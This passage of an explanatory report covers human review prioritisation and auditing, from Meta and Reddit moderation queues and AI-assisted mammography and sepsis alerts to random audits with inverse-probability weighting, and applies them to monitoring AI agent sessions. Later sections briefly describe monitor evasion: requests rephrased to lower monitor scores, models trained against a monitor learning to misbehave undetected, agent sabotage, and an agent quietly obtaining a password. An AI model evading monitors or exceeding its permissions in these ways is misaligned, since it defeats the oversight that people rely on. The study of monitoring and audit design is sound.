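| RedVideo in its second period | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| New Text post | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| New video of unknown type | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The unknown video's future cost is the average of 0 for a BlueVideo and 10 for a RedVideo. Without the cap, it would be 12, and the video would come ahead of the Text post with a score of 15.

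Gocmen and colleagues prove that, on an overloaded platform, the index gets closer to the best possible policy as the platform grows. But the constants in their proof are so large that the guarantee is uninformative below about a trillion posts per period. The practical case for the index therefore depends on their simulations.

For those, they used a simpler version of the score:

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap).

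This rule is the same as the one based on recent views when the cap is zero, and nearly the same as the one based on remaining views when there is no cap. They set the cap at about 9.9 million views, a total that only 1% of the videos in their training data exceeded. Suppose one video has a 2% chance of getting 50 million more views and otherwise gets none, while another is certain to get 400,000. Without the cap, the first has the higher forecast, at one million. With the cap, its forecast is only about 198,000, so the second video comes first if both are equally likely to violate the rules. If the first video starts to spread, its score will rise.

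The simulations used the actual daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos. The data did not show which videos broke the rules, so Gocmen and colleagues gave each one a random probability of violation between 0 and 100%, then used that probability to decide at random whether it was a violation. About 100 videos joined the queue in each of 500 periods, and reviewers could handle between 1% and 20% of them.

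The new index reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two rules based on views. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match their results. The percentage saving in reviews is probably larger than the reduction in views because the videos near the end of the queue matter least, so a platform needs many extra reviews to prevent a few percent more views.

The main weakness of this test is that it assigned violation probabilities at random. As a result, about half of the videos broke the rules, and a video's popularity was unrelated to whether it did. On a real platform, some posts may spread because they are outrageous, and the platform may be worse at judging those than ordinary ones. There were still gains when Gocmen and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities, but the gains were smaller on synthetic data that imitated online advertisements. The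 simulated reviewers also never made mistakes. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which helped fund the study.

The index did much better when it used each video's actual future views instead of predicted ones. Better forecasts might therefore help more than a better ranking rule, although some of this gap comes from chance events that nobody could predict.

### Ranking several queues

A large platform can't put every case in a single queue, because reviewers differ in the languages they speak and the violations they know how to judge. At Facebook in 2021, the software first chose a group of queues, then a queue within it, and then a post. If it always chose the highest-ranking queue, reviewers who could work on two queues might never get to the lower one. Facebook instead gave each queue a fixed share of the reviews.

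Makhijani and colleagues simulated a strict ranking and a fixed split of reviewers' work across three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable reviews were in A and C. When reviewers were scarce, ranking A first, then B, then C produced more review value because most of the effort went to A. With more reviewers, reserving 60% of the work for A and C together and 40% for B was better, apparently because the strict ranking sent the extra reviewers to B before C.

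Another way to keep cases from waiting indefinitely is to raise their priority over time. Facebook tested ranking cases by *p* + *α* × *w*, where *p* is the probability that a case will need escalation and *w* increases with the time it has waited. Raising *α* reduced missed deadlines but lengthened waits for the cases that needed escalation.

Delays can also grow sharply when reviewers have almost no spare time. In one simulation, Facebook moved a queue to its team in Texas, which raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

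### How volunteers order their own queues

Volunteers moderate most communities on Reddit, a discussion site, and can choose the order in which they work. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of these moderators, who together looked after 408 communities. Of the 106 who used Reddit's queue of reported and filtered content, 56 worked through it in order at least some of the time. The survey reached people through communities whose moderators were active on help forums, so this share may not be typical.

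Moderators who chose a particular order gave conflicting reasons. Some started with the newest reports because those disputes were still going on, while others started with the oldest because it seemed fairer or because a filter might be holding back a legitimate post. Some reviewed posts before comments because more people see posts, while others reviewed comments first because they more often contain personal attacks. These moderators were in effect weighing exposure against probability and severity without putting numbers on them.

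One moderator usually had fewer than 150 items in the queue and cleared them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. The order hardly matters in a queue that short, because every item gets reviewed and none waits long once the moderator starts. When people can't finish the queue, however, the order determines which cases they see.

Another moderator looked for clusters of reports, because several from the same thread suggest a larger dispute. Locking that thread could deal with all of them at once. A formula that scores each report separately would not account for this advantage.

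Nearly three-quarters of the moderators had at some point worked on a report while a colleague was working on it too. To avoid this, some started in the middle of the queue or at the opposite end. Ranking cases strictly by expected harm would make this overlap more common if everyone started at the top, unless the software reserved each case for one person.

### Meta's move toward AI review

In January 2025, Meta announced changes that would allow more speech on its platforms. By the end of that year, it was using automated systems more selectively and concentrating enforcement on severe violations and illegal activity, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). When software looks mainly for severe harm, finding lesser violations depends more on user reports, and the councillor's case shows that a person won't necessarily review what users report.

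Meta reports that it removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and less than 0.1% by mistake. More than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct, as were more than 87% on Instagram. But a rate of 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion pieces of content. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

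None of these figures covers harmful posts that Meta left up. For those, Meta labels samples to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. The estimate depends partly on who labels the samples. The estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% late in 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Meta also plans to use AI in these measurements. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, both may miss the same violations.

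Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to newer AI systems. Meta said it would let them lead enforcement only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account. In an early test, AI systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

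By mid-2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report described in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Replacing half of the requests may save less than half of the reviewers' hours, because people keep the harder cases. If those take 1.5 times as long as the average case did before, the hours fall by only a quarter.

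Meta says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. But some Meta employees told the Guardian that the models miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove acceptable posts, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

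Both accounts could be true. A model that is better than people at detecting common scams in English but worse at recognizing satire in a less widely spoken language could be more accurate on average and still cause the problems employees describe. Error rates for each language and type of violation would help show whether this is happening. Internal critics also told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which the company denies.

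The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. As people review fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct the models with, especially on the routine cases that people no longer see.

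## What happened when clinics let software decide how much human attention a case gets?

Most of the public evidence on Meta's shift to AI review comes from the company and its critics. Breast screening offers stronger evidence, because Swedish researchers ran a randomized trial in which software decided how many people would read each scan.

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called double reading. In Germany, the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first one's verdict, and either can refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two radiologists. Some programs instead have another reader settle disagreements, which is called arbitration.

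The second reading takes a lot of work for each additional cancer it finds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, which was 7.2% of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found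 at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
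| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but at their assumed speed of 50 scans an hour, the reduction would save about 970 hours.

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

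The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, but screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy. Some of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such a cancer raises the detection rate, but missing it would not have lowered the rate, because nobody would have known about it.

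### Did triage or the AI's marks find the extra cancers?

Readers in the AI group saw each scan's risk score before reading it. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could then turn on marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. They also had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. No group in the trial had triage without these aids, so nobody can say exactly how much triage and each aid contributed.

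The saving in readings must have come from triage, because marks don't remove a reading. Most of the extra cancers detected were probably found because of the other aids, since taking away a second reader is unlikely to reveal a tumor. If the meta-analysis applied here, dropping every second reading would have missed about 23 cancers among 53,043 women. Triage should have missed fewer, because it kept the second reading for the riskiest scans. The scores, marks and recall instructions apparently led to enough extra detections to more than offset those misses.

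Triage may also have helped indirectly, by collecting most of the cancers in a short list. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If people miss rare targets more often, as they did in the experiments described earlier, readers should do better on a list where one scan in 14 contains a cancer. The researchers wanted the scores to make readers more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. But readers did not simply follow the scores, and recalled only 39% of the women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%.

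The table also shows that about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group were of scans that scored 1 to 7. Those readings found six cancers, which at 50 scans an hour is about 100 hours of reading per cancer.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI scores without showing them to the initial readers. High-scoring scans went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had selected them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with 29% more in MASAI. The difference fits the idea that the aids mattered more than the routing, but the two studies also used different software.

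Cancers that radiologists miss may also get low scores from the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied Transpara to past Norwegian scans. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second was almost unchanged at 44.5%. Many interval cancers were not visible at the earlier screening, so no software could have caught them all. Still, testing the update only on cancers that radiologists had found would have made it look clearly better.

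### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, but the software influenced how much attention they gave it. It tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" alert. If a radiologist using the software judged such a scan unsuspicious, the alert showed the location of the suspected problem and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

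Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 had scans suspicious enough for the safety net. The alert appeared for only 2,233 of them, because readers had already marked the other scans as suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The outcomes of the 1,156 rejected alerts are not yet known.

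After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched back to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better zoom. This gave the AI group easier scans with fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists read each scan and whether the software had tagged it normal. They could not correct for reasons they didn't record, such as radiologists using the software more often when they had time to look carefully. As a check, they ran the same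 analysis with a placebo in place of AI and found a difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so a sizable bias could remain. PRAIM also has no results on interval cancers yet, and some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Readings would fall by 56.7%, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, this would have missed 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal. But the researchers could count those 20 only because radiologists had read the scans. A clinic that stopped reading them would no longer have this count, and would find out that the software had got worse only after women fell ill.

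### Emergency departments

In emergency departments, a nurse usually decides who waits. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five acuity levels, from I for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to V for the least urgent. Giving a patient too low a priority, called under-triage, leaves a dangerous illness untreated for longer. Giving a patient too high a priority, called over-triage, uses beds and staff that sicker patients may need.

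*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 California hospitals with the care patients turned out to need. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They identified only 66% of critically ill patients, but the overall under-triage rate was still low because most patients are not critically ill.

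Reducing either under-triage or over-triage usually increases the other. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* compared that scale with the Emergency Severity Index on 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The index under-triaged about two patients and over-triaged 95, while the SINEH scale under-triaged six and over-triaged 37. The difference of four under-triaged patients could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the index over-triages about 15 more patients for each case of under-triage it prevents.

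A patient's condition can also change in the waiting room, so nurses reassess waiting patients and can move them up. Sax and colleagues judged the initial triage decision partly by treatment that patients received hours later, so some of the errors they counted may have been reasonable assessments of patients who then got worse. An agent's session can similarly become more dangerous as it runs, which is a reason to keep scoring it.

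### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a bad drug combination or an unsuitable dose. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of such alerts. Depending on the study, experts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Common reasons for overriding an alert were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the doctor would monitor the effects.

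An override rate is a poor measure of whether a hospital's doctors are being careless. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that the review covers, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of dosing alerts for patients with kidney problems. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. So about 6% of allergy alerts ended in an inappropriate override, compared with about 69% of kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off the alerts doctors overrode most would treat the two types alike, although the kidney alerts were often right.

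Other alerts are worth removing. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers expected these alerts to be less relevant than most, so the figure doesn't represent medication alerts in general.

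### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It still produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and about 12% of those (843) involved sepsis.

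Staff probably learned nothing new from many of those 843 alerts. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, and staff would have had to check 38 patients to find each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. If staff had followed up every alert as it appeared, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

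Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the tool would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it missed at the low one. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who considered those codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

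Later work suggests the model had partly learned to recognize doctors' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

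Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it outperformed the original in all four. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. But the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly, so staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original.

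The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the detection rate there to about 42%.

### Which conditions carry over to AI oversight?

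PRAIM's safety net interrupted radiologists only when its verdict contradicted theirs, whereas most of the first sepsis model's correct alerts were for patients already getting timely antibiotics. A company could copy the safety net by having reviewers judge a session first and showing them the monitor's evidence only if they approve a session it rated as dangerous. This would add no work when the reviewer and monitor agree, but it can help only with sessions that a person reads.

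In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so it is evidence about the choice between one reader and two. A company monitoring millions of agent sessions usually chooses between one reader and none. A radiologist may also need only half a minute to read a mammogram, while a reviewer may need half an hour to read an agent's log.

Clinics also learn about many of their mistakes without looking for them. A missed tumor usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it, and a biopsy then gives a fairly definite answer. This is how Gommers and colleagues could count interval cancers. Someone will also notice if an AI deletes a database, but may not notice if it leaks a password or gets an analysis subtly wrong. Sepsis is an intermediate case. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so their results would omit any case that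 neither the model nor the doctors recognized.

The rate of breast cancer changes slowly, so a threshold that works one year will probably work the next, at least in the same clinic. There are exceptions, even in medicine. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that scans at 12 British sites differed enough from earlier ones that Google's mammography software needed new thresholds. AI companies replace their models every few months and users keep finding new tasks for them, so a monitor's error rates will need checking much more often than a clinic's thresholds.

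Tumors also don't change in response to a triage policy that gives one reader to scans scoring 9 and two to scans scoring 10. But a person trying to misuse a model can rephrase a request until the monitor gives it a low score, and a developer who trains a model against a monitor may teach it to behave badly in ways the monitor misses. A detection rate measured on last year's cases could therefore overstate this year's, even if harm is no more common than before.

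## What do random audits find out that targeted review cannot?

If people read only the sessions a monitor flags, its detection rate can fall without anyone noticing. In the invented company, reviewers recognize about 58 harmful sessions a day among the 472 flagged ones. They would recognize the same 58 whether the monitor missed 28 harmful sessions or 2,800, although its detection rate would be 72% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

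Targeted review has the selective-labels problem. A bank has the same problem with loans, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Reading more of the flagged sessions doesn't help find the bad sessions that were missed, because those are all among the unflagged ones.

Comparing the monitor with a second automatic system can reveal some of the misuse it misses, but not its true detection rate. Anthropic now has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier,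 which may itself miss harmful conversations. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations and nothing else. Self-assessment would flag 468 of those 600, but it might flag all of the other 400 or none of them, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

A random audit also covers sessions that no automatic system flagged. If reviewers find harm in three of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, about 0.3% of all unflagged sessions are probably harmful.

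### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Most companies will want people to read a larger share of the suspicious sessions than of the ordinary ones. They can do this and still estimate the total amount of harm fairly, as long as every session has some chance of selection and the company knows what that chance is. If a session had a probability *p* of selection, it counts as 1/*p* sessions:

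estimated number of harmful sessions = Σ 1/*p*, summed over the harmful sessions that reviewers find.

For example, suppose a company has 1,000 sessions and time to read 80:

| | Sessions | Read | Chance of selection | Harmful sessions found | Weight | Estimated harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
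| All | 1,000 | 80 | | 21 | | 70 |

Reviewers found harm in 21 of the 80 sessions they read, or 26%, but the weighted estimate is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. The table also gives the monitor's estimated detection rate, 40 out of 70, or 57%.

The method works because a harmful session with a 1-in-30 chance of selection adds 30 to the estimate if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the pair who published it in 1952.

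Large weights make the estimate vary a lot from sample to sample. It would have been 40 if the 30 unflagged sessions had included no harmful ones, and 100 if they had included two. Weighting also cannot correct for sessions that had no chance of selection, because they never appear in the sample.

### How many clean reads are enough?

Often a random audit finds nothing. If a share *r* of sessions is harmful, the probability that *n* random reads include no harmful session is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*:

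| Random reads, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the harmful share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If more than 1% of sessions were harmful, a random sample of 300 would include at least one harmful session more than 95% of the time. Finding none in 300 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, though it could still be 0.5%. In a random sample of *n* sessions, finding one harmful session raises the 95% upper bound on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/*n*.

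If the total number of sessions is much larger than the sample, it hardly affects the bound. But a rate of 1% means 100 harmful sessions out of 10,000, and a million out of 100 million.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful session they read. If they recognize only a share *s*, the bound rises to about 3/(*sn*). The invented company's reviewers, who recognize 80%, would need to read 375 sessions and find none harmful to rule out rates above 1%. If they recognized only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, they would need to read about 2,200.

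Reviewers can also mistake harmless sessions for harmful ones. In the invented company, 30,000 random unflagged sessions would include about eight harmful ones, and reviewers would recognize about seven. If they also misjudged one harmless session in 1,000, they would add 30 false findings, and the company's estimate of missed harm would be more than four times the true amount. Having a second person check the 37 findings would remove most of this error with little effort.

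Social networks face both kinds of mistake when they measure prevalence. As with nudity on Instagram, Meta largely attributes increases in its 2025 estimates of violent content, and of bullying and harassment on Facebook, to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Meta could check how much of such a rise is real by having the newly trained reviewers relabel part of an older sample.

Sampling error is also a problem when violations are this rare. If 0.1% of content views go to a certain kind of violation, measuring that share to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 labels.

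### How financial auditors choose what to check

Financial auditors use a version of the 3/*n* rule called discovery sampling when they look for something so serious that a single instance matters, such as a forged invoice. The auditor picks a rate of forgery that would be unacceptable and draws enough invoices to have a 95% chance of catching at least one forgery at that rate. For a rate of 5%, that takes 59 invoices. The auditor moves on if all 59 are genuine, but stops sampling and starts a full investigation if even one is forged. The same method would suit an AI company looking for deliberate sabotage by its agents, because one case in 300 random sessions would suggest hundreds more in every 100,000.

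When the amount of money misstated matters more than the number of errors, auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives larger invoices a greater chance of selection. Suppose a ledger lists invoices totaling $1 million and the auditor wants a sample of about 100. The auditor picks one dollar in every $10,000 and checks whichever invoice contains it. A $500 invoice has a 5% chance of selection, a $5,000 invoice has a 50% chance, and the auditor is certain to check any invoice of $10,000 or more.

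If the auditor finds that a $500 invoice should have been for $400, inverse-probability weighting again applies, giving the $100 error a weight of 20 and adding $2,000 to the estimated total overstatement. If the auditor finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on that total is about three times the $10,000 interval, or $30,000.

A social network can sample views instead of posts, which makes a post with a million views 1,000 times as likely to be sampled as a post with 1,000 views. An AI company could likewise sample sessions in proportion to the damage an agent's permissions would allow, so that sessions with access to live databases are sampled more often.

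Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding invoices that are missing or too low, because an invoice's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount. Sampling agent sessions by permissions would have a similar weakness. If an agent has found a password without anyone knowing, the company's records will understate what the agent could do, and its session will have too small a chance of selection.

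### Random and targeted tax audits

The IRS, the US tax agency, runs both random and targeted audits, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* explains. For its research audits, the agency groups taxpayers by income and tax credits and draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from within the groups. Auditors go through these returns almost line by line. The results help the agency estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion in 2019.

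The IRS also uses the research audits to train a risk score. If the score predicts a large correction to a return, that return is more likely to get an operational audit, which is meant to collect unpaid tax and usually covers only specific issues. The IRS does not use the results of operational audits to train the score or to estimate how much individuals misreport. This protects the score and the estimates from the selective-labels problem, but it leaves out much of what auditors learn.

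Random audits are unpopular because they burden many people who have done nothing wrong, and the agency was under pressure to cut them further when Henderson and colleagues wrote. Their method combines random and targeted audits and still gives an unbiased estimate, one that is neither too high nor too low on average.

The method is called adaptive bin sampling. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. A formula turns each prediction into a score, and a setting in the formula controls how strongly the scores favor high predictions. The method sorts returns with similar scores into groups. It then repeatedly picks a group at random, with chances proportional to the groups' average scores, and picks a return at random from that group. An invented example with 600 audits shows the result:

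| Group | Returns | Average score | Expected audits | Chance of an audit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.9% | 117 |
| Medium risk | 2,200 | 0.3 | 180 | 8.2% | 12 |
| High risk | 800 | 0.6 | 360 | 45% | 2.2 |

Most of the audits go to returns on which tax is likely owed, but every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting can correct for the imbalance. Another setting guarantees each group a minimum chance of selection, which limits the largest weights.

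Henderson and colleagues tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated these audits as the whole population of taxpayers, so they knew the right answer. Each year, every method had to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it learned the results only after a year's delay. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is their standard deviation from run to run:

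| How the method chose returns and made its estimate | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
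| The same returns, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions produced an estimate with a 16.4% bias. Adding some random audits cut the bias to 6.1%, with little or no loss of revenue.

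The steadier version of adaptive bin sampling gave almost unbiased estimates, but they varied more than those from a fully random sample. Its 600 audits estimated the tax gap about as well as 216 random audits would, but brought in 3.2 times as much money as 600 random audits.

An unbiased estimate isn't necessarily close to the truth in any one year. Taking bias and spread together, the steadier version was typically off by about 25%, while the model's estimate with some random audits was typically off by about 10%, even though it was biased. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public policy uses, because the model's estimate has no guarantee. They could calculate its 6.1% bias only because they already knew the right answer. In practice, nobody would know whether the bias was 6% or 30%. Averaging estimates over several years reduces random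 errors, but not a bias that is the same every year.

The test treated the auditors' findings as the right answer, a weakness that also affects AI oversight. Research audits may miss a lot of misreporting at very high incomes. The IRS adjusts its official estimates for misreporting that auditors have trouble finding, and a company would likewise have to adjust its estimates for harm that reviewers miss.

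### Sampling more often where the model is unsure

Adaptive bin sampling uses the model to choose the returns but not to calculate the estimate. Active statistical inference, which the statisticians Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2024, uses a model for both. People review a case more often when its uncertainty score is high. The estimate starts from the model's predictions for all cases and then corrects them using the errors that people find:

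estimated total = Σ *f* over all cases + Σ (*y* − *f*)/*p* over the reviewed cases.

Here *f* is the model's predicted probability of harm, *y* is 1 if the reviewer finds harm and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the chance that a person reviews the case. The corrections match the model's total error on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly.

Active statistical inference helps when the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose 100 sessions are all harmful, the model gives each a 98% probability of harm, and each has a 1-in-10 chance of review. People will review ten on average, but they might review seven or 13. With inverse-probability weighting alone, each reviewed session counts as ten, so the estimate would be 70 or 130. With active statistical inference, the estimate starts at 98 and each review adds ten times the model's error of 0.02, or 0.2, so the estimate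 would be 99.4 or 100.6. In Zrnic and Candès's tests on survey, census and protein data, the method needed fewer labels than uniform random sampling to reach the same precision.

The model's confident mistakes remain difficult to correct for. Suppose it gives a harmful session a 1% probability of harm, with such high confidence that the session has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of review. Reviewing the session would add 990 to the estimate. Nearly always, nobody reviews it, so the estimate is slightly too low and its margin of error is misleadingly small. Including some uniform random sampling limits this problem by preventing any session's chance of review from becoming tiny.

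### Anthropic's review of contractor transcripts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described the contractor chats that had run without bioweapon filters for eleven months. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to The Next Web. The setting that turned off the filters also excluded the chats from every review process, so even a random audit of the traffic under review would not have included them.

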